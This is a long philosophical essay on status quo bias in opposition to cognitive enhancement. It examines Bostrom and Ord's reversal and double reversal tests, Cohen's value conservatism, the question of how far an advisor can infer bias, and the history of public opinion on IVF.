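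Caviola and colleagues cite evidence that university students were more likely to call artificial cognitive enhancers morally wrong than herbal ones. But this suggests a preference for what seems natural, which would also favor a new herbal extract. They also mention coffee, which some countries once banned and hardly anyone now objects to. This change may reflect status quo bias, but people also learned a great deal about coffee by drinking it.

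The step from consumer choices to moral judgments about enhancement is therefore mostly inference. The inference is reasonable, because a tendency that appears in so many kinds of decision probably also affects ethical judgments. But some evidence fits it badly. Participants in the brain-implant experiments by Koverola and colleagues generally accepted improvements within the human range, which they should have objected to if they were attached to a person's present state. Perhaps they were attached to the present human range instead, but if status quo bias can mean attachment to either, it can explain almost any objection.

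The effect that Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured is also too small to produce the present majorities against enhancement. Among Americans who took a side in Pew Research Center's 2022 survey, about 81% thought that widespread use of brain chips for faster thinking would be bad for society. If we treat these people as choosing the status quo and apply the formula in reverse, we find that about 77% would still oppose the chips were neither option the status quo. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the formula holds for moral questions, and because Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real life than in a questionnaire.

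Researchers could test for status quo bias directly by telling half the participants that schools already give every child a safe memory pill and asking whether they should stop, and telling the other half that schools are considering the pill and asking whether they should start. If both groups had the same facts about safety and the first approved of the pill much more, that would be evidence of status quo bias in a moral judgment. Caviola and colleagues suggest checking whether people change their minds after working through the reversal test, in which anyone who opposes raising a trait considers whether lowering it would be good. A change of mind would be harder to interpret, because a good argument can also persuade people who were never biased.

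Even with a clear result, an advisor could not tell whether the person it is talking to is biased. In the safety-budget question, 39% of students chose the 30–70 split when no split was marked as the existing one, and 54% did when it was. Roughly seven in ten of those who kept the existing split would have chosen it anyway, so an advisor that told each of them they had status quo bias would usually be wrong.

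### What is wrong with preferring what exists

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs, so for them it is an error by definition. Nebel leaves irrationality out of the definition and argues that the bias is sometimes rational and that many economists have no grounds to deny this.

Economists often assume that people's reasons come from their preferences. On this view, no desire is irrational in itself, and we can criticise a preference only for flaws such as resting on ignorance or drawing an arbitrary distinction. Nebel argues that neither criticism works against status quo bias in general.

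More information would remove the bias in some people, such as those who stay in a bad job because they can't picture another. But experimenters have also found it in people who seem to know the options equally well. A critic who argues that an ideally rational chooser would ignore which option is the existing one is assuming that the existing state doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

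Preferring what exists might seem arbitrary, even absurd, like a preference that the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined. Someone cares about pain in the ordinary way except on future Tuesdays, and would rather suffer hours of agony next Tuesday than a slight pain on any other day. This seems absurd, perhaps because "pain, except on a Tuesday" is an artificial category. But "what exists now" is hardly more artificial than "what happens to me", and most of us think it rational to care specially about ourselves.

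Nebel then imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without expense or accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. They are probably right, but only because nothing about driving on the left is worth keeping for its own sake. Someone who thinks all reasons come from preferences can't make that claim about value.

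Nebel's argument is persuasive about people who stand by their preference for what exists, but less so about people who don't. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students noticed the wording that marked one option as the existing state, they said it should make little difference. The wording had misled them by their own standards, and an economist can point this out without a theory of what is valuable. Caviola and colleagues' argument relies on people making this sort of mistake. They accept that it isn't irrational to value the existing state for its own sake after reflection, but they think few people do.

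It matters how an objector responds to the suggestion that he is biased. A man who opposes memory drugs might realise that he would have no complaint if people had always taken them, and decide that his objection was only habit. Another might think it over and still want human beings to stay roughly as they are. The experiments give us no grounds for calling the second man irrational, although he may still be wrong about what is worth keeping.

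### Cohen's reason to keep what we have

Nebel draws on the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when equal or better ones could replace them. This view is conservative about value, though Cohen was not conservative in his politics. He thought that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you value the first statue only for the beauty it contains.

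Nebel adds the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Nobody thinks the new children make up for the ones he lost, and they wouldn't even if they were cleverer and kinder.

The principle allows a different reading of some of the evidence. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention a small German town that had to move because it stood on a coal deposit. The government offered scores of plans for the new site, and the townspeople chose one much like the winding layout of the old town. The two economists present this as status quo bias, since the old layout was probably inefficient. Cohen could reply that the townspeople were saving what they could of a place they had reason to love.

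Under the principle, someone can oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence without contradiction. Nebel says either change could damage existing things of value, such as our present ways of life.

Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu replied to Cohen in 2013. They suspected that his principle expressed status quo bias, in which case Cohen may only have turned a common tendency into a theory. Cohen had tried to preempt this objection by saying that Bostrom and Ord were discussing only the value of consequences, whereas his principle concerns how we should treat valuable things. Nebel rejects that defence because the world may be better in one respect when people preserve what they have reason to preserve. Nebel therefore agrees with the three critics that the principle supports status quo bias, but concludes that the bias is sometimes rational.

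But the critics have a point that if people would find the principle attractive whether or not it was true, its attractiveness is weak evidence for it. The Job example is convincing, but it is about children, and we have special reasons not to treat people as replaceable. The statue example is less convincing, because many people would accept the exchange if the new statue were much better.

Cohen's principle also covers less of human enhancement than one might expect. The old statue is gone once the sculptor replaces it, but a woman who takes a memory drug still exists afterwards. Parents who choose among embryos aren't replacing a child they already have. Enhancement might, however, destroy practices and ways of life, such as a sport that depends on natural talent, or the custom of having children without choosing their traits. Sandel values that custom highly, and Cohen's principle gives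 his objection some support without requiring him to show that the present level of any talent is ideal.

Other philosophers accept the intuition but doubt Cohen's account of it. Nebel (2021) points out in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that we have no reason to preserve even a beautiful sandcastle for ever. Nebel also imagines that All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, has become a Christian rock label but could change back. Cohen would surely want it to change back, but his principle protects whatever valuable things now exist, so it gives some reason to keep the label. Similarly, once enhancement had given most people better memories, Cohen's principle would favour keeping the new way of life and give no reason to restore ours.

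Nebel now prefers to base conservatism on concern for things that can fare well or badly. This weakens the case against enhancement, because concern for a person is a reason to give her whatever would be good for her. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on our attachment to what is already part of our lives. Losing such things hurts, and people who are always looking for something better are seldom content. On Quigley's account, the reason to keep something comes from the people attached to it and weakens as their attachment fades. Attachment can also be excessive. An advisor could apply this version, for example by asking a client what she would miss if she took an enhancement drug.

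In the 2015 paper, Nebel says that the reason to keep existing things may not outweigh the reasons for raising human intelligence, and warns that people can use it to rationalise a dislike of change. It gives no support to preserving injustice or harm. Where good and bad are mixed, as with slavery and the pyramids in ancient Egypt, Nebel thinks the injustice and harm usually matter more. Our present mental limits are similarly mixed, because they are part of a way of life that people value but also cause car crashes and medical errors, which nobody has any reason to preserve.

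### Enhancing people in order to conserve

Someone who accepts Cohen's principle might even favour some enhancements. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu noted that drugs to extend life would preserve the lives people already have, and that drugs to improve mood could preserve a marriage. A broader version of the argument is that other technologies are changing our lives anyway, so refusing to enhance people won't keep things as they are.

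Suppose a surgeon has spent decades learning to make very precise movements, and her hospital is about to replace her with robots that are more precise and never tire. She will lose much of what she values in her life. If drugs could steady her hands and help her concentrate for longer, the hospital might get better results and she could keep her work. Enhancement may also help democracy. If officials rely on software whose decisions ordinary people can't follow, citizens with greater mental powers might better understand how their government treats them and be better able to object.

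This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that banning enhancement would leave everything else unchanged. It is a weaker argument for any particular drug, because it depends on enhanced people keeping up with the machines. A drug that steadies the hands improves the surgeon once, while the robots will likely keep improving, so she might need one enhancement after another and still lose her job. The hospital could also keep employing her unenhanced, though it would then have to explain to patients why a robot that operates better wasn't treating them.

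## The reversal test and the double reversal test

Experiments can show that a group of people tends to prefer whatever already exists, but not whether that tendency is behind one person's objection to enhancement. Bostrom and Ord suggest checking by asking the objector about the opposite change. If a drug that improved everyone's memory would make life worse, would a drug that weakened it make life better? Most people will say no, and they then have to explain why our present level of memory is the right one.

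### Sixty levels and two peaks

The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction, such as raising a population's average intelligence, would have bad overall consequences. That person then considers changing it in the opposite direction. If this also seems bad overall, "the onus is on those who reach these conclusions" to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord write, "we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias".

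The test relies on an argument about local optima. A local optimum is a level from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. Suppose average intelligence could be at any of 60 levels. The consequences for society are best at levels 15 and 45, and they get steadily worse with distance from the nearer of the two. Someone who opposes both a small step up and a small step down is claiming that we are at level 15 or level 45, because from any other level a small step in at least one direction would be an improvement. If we had no idea how we came to be at our level, the chance of being at one of those two would be 2 in 60, or about 3%.

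The argument is weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote. In the same example, a change of ten levels in either direction would make things worse from any level within four of a peak, which includes eighteen of the sixty levels. So a person who opposes both a huge boost to memory and a huge loss of it makes a fairly modest claim. This matters because people objected most to implants that took someone beyond the human range in experiments by Koverola and colleagues.

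The 3% figure also assumes that nothing holds the parameter at a peak. A doctor who refuses to raise or lower a healthy patient's temperature by two degrees isn't biased, because the body regulates its temperature and works badly outside a narrow range. If there is an even chance that such a process has put a parameter at a peak, the overall chance that it is at one rises from 3% to about 52%.

Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that natural levels are unlikely to be the best ones by our values, whether or not we are utilitarians. They don't think these levels are random, but evolution, the environment and social pressures didn't set them according to what we value. They conclude that we have some reason to change the natural level, but their argument doesn't establish whether to raise or lower it. Nearly everyone would choose to raise intelligence, but people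 may disagree about which way to change a brain chemical such as serotonin.

### Four ways to pass

Bostrom and Ord describe four kinds of explanation that could satisfy the test, and argue that none justifies objecting to a safe and affordable boost to intelligence.

Evolution may already have brought some human traits close to their best level. If people whose hearts were too large or too small for their bodies tended to die young, the present ratio is probably about right. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this reasoning applies to intelligence. Our distant ancestors had no need to read, do sums or concentrate on abstract material for hours. A bigger brain also needs more food, and a bigger head made birth more dangerous, but both drawbacks are smaller now. Evolution may also have missed some improvements that need several mutations at once. And it favours traits that lead to more descendants,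 which can include a talent for cheating and plunder.

These are good reasons to doubt that average intelligence is ideal, but they give less support to any particular drug. If a drug works by making the brain burn more energy, it gives us something our ancestors did not have enough food to sustain. If it seems to have no drawbacks, we should wonder why evolution did not already produce the same effect.

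Transition costs are a different kind of explanation, because citing them doesn't require claiming that the present level is best. Few people doubt that metric units are better than miles and pounds, but the disruption of switching might outweigh the benefits for the United States. A cleverer population would need new school curricula and harder games, and some ordinary parents would struggle with very clever children. Bostrom and Ord reply that the benefits would last, while the transition would happen only once. Schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and nobody wishes that the clever children of less clever parents had been duller.

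This reply doesn't adequately address permanent losses. Someone who accepts Cohen's conservatism about value can answer that a lost way of life stays lost. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) deny that his view supports a sweeping objection to enhancement, but even they think it may limit which means of enhancement people should use.

Kean Birch, whom Bostrom and Ord had quoted as an opponent of enhancement, points to another drawback of change in his reply, *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008). He cites the economist Richard Layard's view that a loss affects people's happiness about twice as much as an equal gain. If a change brings gains worth 10 and losses worth 6, and the losses hurt twice as much, the result is minus 2, and the present level could be a real local optimum simply because people are used to it. However, Bostrom and Ord mention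 evidence that people overestimate how long their reactions to events will last. Once the extra hurt had faded, the same change would be worth plus 4. Birch's point is therefore a better reason to make the change slowly than to reject it permanently.

Someone might also oppose a change because, even if we are not at a peak, the possible losses could be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that unexpected results can also be good. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Cleverer people might also be better at stopping pandemics and at spotting dangers that we don't yet understand. But the tribe could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, and the example is not neutral, since we are the ones who enjoy the results.

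The remaining explanation comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that we should benefit only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On this view, we may have no moral reason to create cleverer people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would approve of selecting embryos for severe intellectual disability, and that whatever explains this may also favour selecting for higher intelligence. But it may not, because someone can want every child to reach an ordinary level without wanting any child to exceed it. Their better reply is that people alive now would benefit from a cleverer younger generation that could find cures and support them in old age.

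For an adult deciding about herself, person-affecting ethics is hardly an obstacle. Nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so she needs a reason to think becoming slightly more intelligent would be bad for her. A huge increase might turn her into a different person, but Bostrom and Ord point out that children change enormously as they grow up, and that we don't think this is bad for them.

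### The council that nearly asked

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own argument in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). In a passage from the chapter on slowing ageing, which Bostrom and Ord quote, the members suggested that too long a life, "with its end out of sight and mind", might be worth less. They recognised that this could imply that people had already gone too far and should, if possible, undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. They wrote that they did not favour doing so and did not consider the present lifespan ideal either, then dropped the subject.

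Sandel, who sat on the council, had raised a similar question. According to Reason's *You Shouldn't Live So Long*, he asked whether people were more heroic when they could expect to live only to 48 and, if so, whether we should cut life expectancy from 78 to encourage heroism. The magazine's writer applied the question to the worry that long lives would slow innovation by delaying the succession of generations. If that were right, shorter lives should speed innovation up, yet innovation has been fastest where people live longest. This is weak evidence, because rich societies tend to have both.

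The council could refuse to shorten lives without contradicting itself, but its refusal suggests that the members gave little weight to their own claim that an awareness of death makes life more valuable. If they were right, people who expected to die at 48 had more of this value, and the members would evidently give it up for another thirty years of life. They should therefore have explained why gaining thirty more would be a worse trade. They might have argued that each extra year is worth less after ninety, when friends have died and little is new. That would be the right kind of explanation, and researchers could partly check it by asking very old people.

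The council noted that average lifespan had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum had barely changed, so its members may have cared mainly about the maximum. Bostrom and Ord reply that the same question then applies to the maximum. Anyone who thinks a maximum of about 120 years is better than both 100 and 140 has to explain why.

### Attempts that can backfire

So far the test compares levels of a trait, but people can only attempt to reach a level, and those attempts can backfire. An objector can therefore say that trying to improve on the present level would do more harm than good on average, without claiming that the present level is best.

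Suppose a programme to raise intelligence has an 80% chance of succeeding and raising wellbeing by 10 units, and a 20% chance of going wrong and lowering it by 50. The expected change in wellbeing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 units. Someone can therefore agree that higher intelligence would be better and still reasonably oppose the programme, even though it would probably succeed.

Bostrom and Ord accept that uncertainty favours the status quo when expected losses exceed expected gains, and they stipulate that the method in their example is medically safe. But as worded, their test still requires the objector to explain why the parameter can't be improved, and a sensible opponent doesn't need to claim that much. Also, a client asking about a real drug can't stipulate that it is safe.

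In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the reversal test and clarify its burden of proof, and that they overlook one way of meeting that burden. Clarke also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

The test can't settle a dispute between two people with rival intuitions about risk. If the chance of backfiring is 10% instead of 20%, the same programme is worth plus 4, and its value turns negative once that chance exceeds one in six. Two people who share every value and agree about the ideal level of intelligence may therefore disagree about the programme because one of them thinks that meddling with complicated things usually ends badly. Asking them whether lower intelligence would be good doesn't resolve the disagreement, because both will say no.

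A fair reply on behalf of Bostrom and Ord is that people who distrust attempts to raise intelligence usually approve of schools and of keeping lead out of petrol, which were also attempts to improve how people think. An objector who fears that meddling backfires has to say what makes a drug or a gene edit more dangerous. Often they can give a good answer, such as that parents can change a child's school but not a gene edit. The dispute is then about that difference, which the test helped to find even though it can't settle the dispute.

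### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord offer the double reversal test partly to deal with transition costs, which are hard to weigh without relying on the intuitions that may be biased. In their story, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage, and surely people should take it.

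Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will gradually recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than before the disaster. If the average started at 100, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the disaster | 0 | 0 | 100 |
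| Poisoned, without therapy | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poisoned, with therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| After the poison has gone | 0 | +10 | 110 |

To keep the average at 100, people would have to poison the water themselves or perhaps undergo brain surgery, which seems absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let the average rise to 110, it would also have been good to raise it to 110 if nobody had ever poisoned the water. In general, suppose someone thinks both raising and lowering a parameter would be bad. If that person would use an intervention to offset a natural change, and would not undo the intervention once the natural change ended, there is "a strong prima facie case" for the intervention even without the natural change.

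The story separates two meanings of "status quo". One is the present level of intelligence, which the therapy protects at first. The other is whatever happens if nobody acts, which by the end is a rise in intelligence. Bostrom and Ord also think the final judgment already accounts for evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics, since anyone who would let the average rise has presumably decided that none of these is reason enough to stop it.

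The difficulty is that people know more at the end of the story than at the beginning, because the therapy by then has years of use behind it. Suppose they first gave it a 20% chance of some hidden, delayed harm, and years without trouble have reduced this to 5%. With the same gains and losses as in the earlier example, the expected result rises from −2 to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. A person who would refuse the therapy today in a healthy population, but would not undo it after all those years, is simply responding to the evidence. Accepting it during the emergency was also reasonable, because the alternative was certain brain damage.

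Bostrom and Ord can answer that their therapy was safe by stipulation, so its track record adds no new information. This reply works for their imaginary case, and also against anyone whose fear is social, such as the fear that a more intelligent population would be more competitive or invent worse weapons, because the average stayed at 100 throughout the poisoning and nobody has learned what a population averaging 110 is like. But the fear about a real drug is often about what it does to the body over twenty years, and then the final judgment depends on the very information that a person deciding now lacks.

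The final judgment may also be easy for reasons unrelated to intelligence, because poisoning a city's water is horrible in itself and omission bias favours leaving the water alone. A fairer version would replace the permanent therapy with a daily pill. Once the poison had gone, people would have to keep taking the pill to stay at 110, and would return to 100 if they stopped. An opponent of enhancement who would keep taking it has much better reason to doubt her position than one who only refuses to poison the water.

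Bostrom and Ord consider two ways in which the history might matter. First, people might have got used to the therapy, so that a rise in intelligence would upset them less, though Bostrom and Ord doubt this would make much difference. Second, a direct enhancement might set a precedent for further ones. They answer this second point by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's. They challenge the reader to say when people should have refused the therapy or preserved the damage. But by the second poisoning, people would have lived with an average IQ of 110 and would know how that had turned out. The series is persuasive only if each rise turns out well, which is what an opponent doubts.

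The philosopher Christian Weidemann (2009), in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics*, objects that the double test, though sometimes useful, can obscure the practical question about an enhancement, which is often whether its benefits justify what it takes to achieve them. In the story, the disaster forces society to develop the therapy and treat the whole population, so by the time the poison fades, keeping the higher level takes almost no further effort or money. A health minister deciding whether to pay for the programme without such a disaster can't learn the answer from this story.

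### Objections the tests leave standing

Both tests concern only consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some enhancements are wrong whatever their results, as someone might think about designing a child who can't consent. They believe the tests can still help when such an objection relies partly on consequences. For instance, if someone says that parents should not have more control over their children's traits, we can ask whether parents should have less, since they already influence those traits by choosing a partner or an embryo. They concede that Sandel may pass this test, because he seems to think that parents already exert too much influence.

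The tests can also favour leaving things alone. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, cars and doorways made for present heights. In a double reversal test, if growth hormone had been preventing a fall in average height and the cause of the fall then disappeared, people might sensibly stop taking it. Bostrom and Ord call the example artificial, since the real rise in height comes from better nutrition and is welcome.

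Objections about fairness are more complicated. Suppose only the rich can afford a boost to intelligence, and an opponent thinks it would bring 10 units of benefit but 12 units of harm through added inequality. A small reduction in rich people's intelligence should then cause about 10 units of harm and bring about 12 units of benefit through greater equality. Few opponents would welcome slight brain damage among the rich, so they have to explain why they oppose both changes. If they answer that damaging people is wrong even when the benefits outweigh the harm, they are no longer arguing from consequences. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether the world would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS drugs until everyone could have them.

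They accept an exception for someone who is already at the average. If three friends are equally well off, making one of them better or worse off makes the three unequal, so there is a reason why the present level is best for equality. An opponent who cares a great deal about equality can therefore pass the test in such a case without showing status quo bias.

### People as sets of dials

Birch argued in an earlier article that if all parents chose more intelligent children, the benefits would cancel out. The reversal test is quite effective against this argument, because the same reasoning implies that lowering everyone's intelligence, for example with a little lead in the water, would harm nobody.

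In the 2008 reply, Birch objects that raising and lowering intelligence can be bad for unrelated reasons. Enhancement might threaten equality, while making people less intelligent would threaten justice. This answer is possible but incomplete, because someone who gives it still has to explain why the two dangers balance at the current level and not ten IQ points higher.

Birch also doubts that intelligence lies on a single continuous scale. Bostrom and Ord had anticipated this by allowing separate tests for memory, verbal fluency and other abilities. A better criticism is that we may value intelligence so highly because present society rewards it, in which case the wish for enhancement itself reflects status quo bias. That seems right about a pill for passing exams, but less convincing about the ability to understand a disease well enough to cure it, which would be worth having in almost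 any society.

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accuses Bostrom and Ord of a false choice between believing that human traits are already at their best and endorsing enhancement. This is unfair to the simple test, which accepts transition costs and risk as reasons to leave even imperfect traits unchanged. Nordmann admits that the charge does not apply straightforwardly to the double test, but he thinks that test shows even more clearly that Bostrom and Ord see a human being as "a collection of parameters" to be adjusted one at a time.

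This objection has some merit. Traits that developed together may fit one another as a key fits a lock. Making the key slightly thinner or thicker would stop it from working, though a different key and lock might work better than the original pair. If memory is matched in this way to our ability to forget insults or ignore distractions, a small increase and a small decrease in memory alone could both be harmful, and the 3% figure would be far too low. But the objector needs some evidence of the match, because an objection based only on the claim that everything is connected would also rule out spectacles.

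Nordmann's complaint about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. People who want action on climate change have to produce evidence that the danger is real. He argues that Bostrom and Ord instead require justification from those who decline to prepare for an unknowable future. Nordmann compares this to creationists' demand that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt.

The comparison is too harsh, because the burden of proof depends on what each person is claiming. Someone who says that more intelligence would make the world worse can fairly be asked to defend that claim. But if someone simply doesn't want a brain implant, they have made no claim about the world, and the seller should have to show that the implant works and is safe. Most people who talk to an advisor about their own bodies are in the second position.

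Supporters of enhancement can also be biased. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents could accuse them of favouring the new. In *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, Hofmann (2019) says that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology, and that unwarranted optimism, which he calls progress bias, may be just as strong. He proposes a test for progress bias as well. An advisor could similarly ask an enthusiast whether he would want the same drug, with the same trial results, if it had been sold in pharmacies since 1950.

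### What a failed test entitles an advisor to say

*OMIT the Action* (2026), a paper on omission bias in language models, includes a prompt that an advisor can use to check its own leanings before it questions anyone else's. The model first gives a tentative yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then imagines the same situation with the default reversed, so that whatever would have happened automatically now requires a decision, and judges that version afresh before giving its final answer to the original dilemma. The prompt reverses the default but not the direction of the proposed change, so it is closer to the poisoned water example than to the simple reversal test.

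Suppose a man tells an advisor that it would be bad for people to have better memories than they do now. He agrees that worse memories would be bad too, but after some thought he can't say what is special about the present level, so he fails the reversal test. The advisor can tell him that he hasn't yet given a reason to think better memories would be bad, and that status quo bias is one possible explanation for his view.

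The AI advisor should not tell someone who fails the test that he is biased, because many people can't explain sound judgments. As an invented example, suppose 30% of those who object to memory drugs do so out of status quo bias, and 80% of these biased objectors fail the test. Suppose half of the other objectors also fail, because they have a reason but can't put it into words. Out of 100 objectors, 24 biased people and 35 unbiased people would fail, so failing would raise the chance that a person is biased from 30% to only about 41%. Failure is strong evidence of bias only if unbiased people usually pass, and nobody has shown that they do.

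The advisor can improve the evidence by helping him look for his reason. It might suggest that the drug could have delayed effects, that people need to forget some things, or that he values a way of life that better memories would disturb. He may pick whichever reason sounds most respectable, so the advisor should also ask what would change his mind. If he chooses delayed effects but would feel the same after thirty years of clean trials, safety was not his reason.

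If none of the answers fits, the advisor may reasonably give less weight to his claim that better memories would have bad consequences. It still can't dismiss an objection he holds on other grounds, such as a belief that the drug would be a kind of cheating. This also doesn't show that he should take the drug. At most, the argument about peaks suggests that some change to human memory would be an improvement if it worked as intended. The trials would have to show whether this pill at this dose does that.

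## Opposition that faded

People who expect present objections to enhancement to fade often point to medical practices that once shocked many people and are now ordinary, usually in vitro fertilisation (IVF), vaccination and pain relief in childbirth. Only vaccination has much claim to be enhancement, since it gives healthy people a protection they lacked. IVF treats infertility and anaesthesia relieves pain, so both are medicine and are relevant to enhancement only by analogy. The usual account of each case is also partly wrong.

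### Kass and the first IVF baby

In IVF, a doctor takes eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilises them in a dish and places one or more embryos in her womb. By 1971 the British researchers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe had grown human embryos for several days but had not produced a baby. In an article that November, Leon Kass, who later defended repugnance as a guide to wrongdoing, asked doctors to stop trying until they could show the method was safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972) reprints the article.

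Kass's main objection was the risk to the child. Researchers had bred apparently normal mice by IVF, but only 4% of the eggs they started with became live mice, and nobody had checked systematically for slight or late-appearing defects. Nobody had managed it in monkeys. An adult may accept an unknown danger for herself, and parents may accept one for a sick child who needs treatment, but an IVF child isn't sick and can't consent. Kass thought it wrong to choose unknown hazards for a child and at the same time give the child "life in which to face them".

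The risk of birth defects was a good reason to study monkeys first. Kass asked only that IVF cause no more defects than ordinary conception, and the Congressional Research Service estimated that about 5% of American babies had a defect. But Kass admitted that the risk could be fully known only from human births, so doctors could not have settled the question before the first one.

Kass also denied that IVF was a treatment. A woman with blocked fallopian tubes is as infertile after the birth as before, so in his view the doctor has treated only her desire for a child. People make a similar complaint about enhancement, that it serves wishes and not health. The complaint isn't convincing against IVF, because glasses don't cure short-sightedness either, and few people would say an optician treats only the desire to see.

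He also worried that doctors would exploit the hopes of childless couples, and that laboratory fertilisation would lead to cloning and to growing babies outside the womb.

In the early 1970s, the loudest critics of the new reproductive science were scientists, ethicists and philosophers, and the public had not yet organised against it. Some doctors thought Kass was scaremongering. *From Natural Fertilization to Bokanovskikication* (1972), a letter to the journal that had published him, accused him of reviving old fears of Nazism.

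The bioethicist LeRoy Walters later reviewed the debate in a paper for the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a US government inquiry. Walters ranked twelve issues roughly by how often writers on ethics raised them. Risk to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and whether IVF was unnatural ninth.

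### What Americans thought in 1978

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in England on 25 July 1978. According to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, her family received vicious hate mail. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) describes a Gallup poll of Americans from 4 to 7 August, in which 60% favoured the procedure, about 27% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. Catholics favoured it by 56% to 32%, although their Church had called it illicit.

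A Harris poll found in 1969 that most Americans opposed IVF. If opinion really turned between then and August 1978, the likelier reason is the news that the first IVF baby was healthy. Familiarity can hardly be the reason, because she was still the only IVF baby in the world and was less than two weeks old.

The size of the change is uncertain, though, because the pollsters asked different questions. Gallup described a married couple who could not otherwise have a child, and the only reason it gave for opposing the operation was that it was "not natural", with no mention of birth defects or discarded embryos. Meyer and colleagues cite a Harris figure of more than 60% in favour, but the Harris survey that the Ethics Advisory Board reprinted, of 1,501 women in the same week, found 52% in favour, 24% against and 24% unsure.

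The women's approval also came with conditions. While 85% wanted IVF to be available to married couples who could not conceive, only 21% would have offered it to unmarried couples and 11% to lesbians or gay men. And 63% would have prohibited IVF until further tests had shown how it affected birth defects. Kass had proposed nearly the same restriction in 1971. At least 48% of the women must have wanted infertile married couples to have access to IVF, but only after further tests.

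Among the women who disapproved, 47% said the procedure was unnatural and 30% gave moral or religious reasons. Their most common objection was low on Walters's list.

### A partial change of mind

Kass testified to the same inquiry after Louise Brown's birth. On balance, he still opposed going ahead, "though less intensely so". Kass (1979) recalled in another essay that in the early 1970s he had concluded it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers at all. Now he had no objection in principle to a married couple using their own eggs and sperm, and he thought most people were right to share the Browns' joy.

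On safety, he agreed with cautious experts that doctors still knew too little, but he no longer wanted an especially strict standard. Society lets people who carry genetic diseases have children, so he thought a risk about the same as in ordinary conception should be enough, and that it was unfair to demand more of infertile couples. He even wondered whether the love of parents who had longed for a child might make up for a slightly higher risk.

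He continued to oppose experiments on embryos, federal funding and any public encouragement of surrogacy or embryo donation, though he did not want a legal ban on IVF.

Kass said he could not decide whether his weaker feelings came from "greater understanding" or "greater callousness". On risk, we can partly answer for him, because he gave a new argument, about treating infertile couples fairly, that is good whether or not he had also grown used to the idea. The overall weakening of his feelings is harder to judge. One reason he gave was that other social changes, including legal abortion, already threatened the values he was defending. Those changes might make IVF matter less without making it harmless.

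Kass's predictions about where IVF would lead were mostly accurate. He expected clinics to store embryos commercially, strangers to supply eggs and embryos, women to carry other people's children, and scientists to alter embryos' genes, all of which has happened. Kass said his argument was more about reasons than prediction. If the need to treat involuntary childlessness justifies IVF, it already justifies using a surrogate or a donor. He was right, but this counts against IVF only if surrogacy and donation are wrong, and many families who have used them would say they are not.

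### Healthy children, but too many at once

More than ten million children have been born through IVF, and the widespread abnormality that critics feared has not appeared, though a small risk remains. In a 2012 study of about 309,000 Australian births, Michael Davies and colleagues reported that 8.3% of children conceived with fertility treatment had a birth defect, compared with 5.8% of other children. After they adjusted for differences between the parents, most of the gap disappeared for standard IVF. It remained for a variant in which the doctor injects a single sperm into the egg, though men's infertility may explain some of that.

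The public may now be a little too confident in IVF's safety. In Verasight's *Most Americans know IVF success depends on age and health* (2025), only 6% of Americans said that IVF raises the risk of birth defects, and the pollster classed that belief as false.

IVF did harm many children in another way. To improve the chance of pregnancy, doctors used to transfer two, three or more embryos at once, and in the 1990s more than a quarter of British IVF births were twins or triplets. These babies are much more likely to be born early, to be dangerously small and to have cerebral palsy, and carrying them is riskier for the mother. The critics were right that IVF would injure some children, but they were mostly wrong about the cause, and in 1971 Kass did not mention the danger of multiple births.

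IVF clinics reduced the number of premature triplets, so people didn't have to get used to them. Doctors transferred one embryo and froze the others for later attempts, and by 2022 only about 4% of British IVF births were multiple.

### The embryos left over

Embryo freezing made a different objection more pressing, because clinics now hold large numbers of embryos that no one will ever use. Someone who believes human life deserves protection once an egg is fertilised has more to object to now than in 1978.

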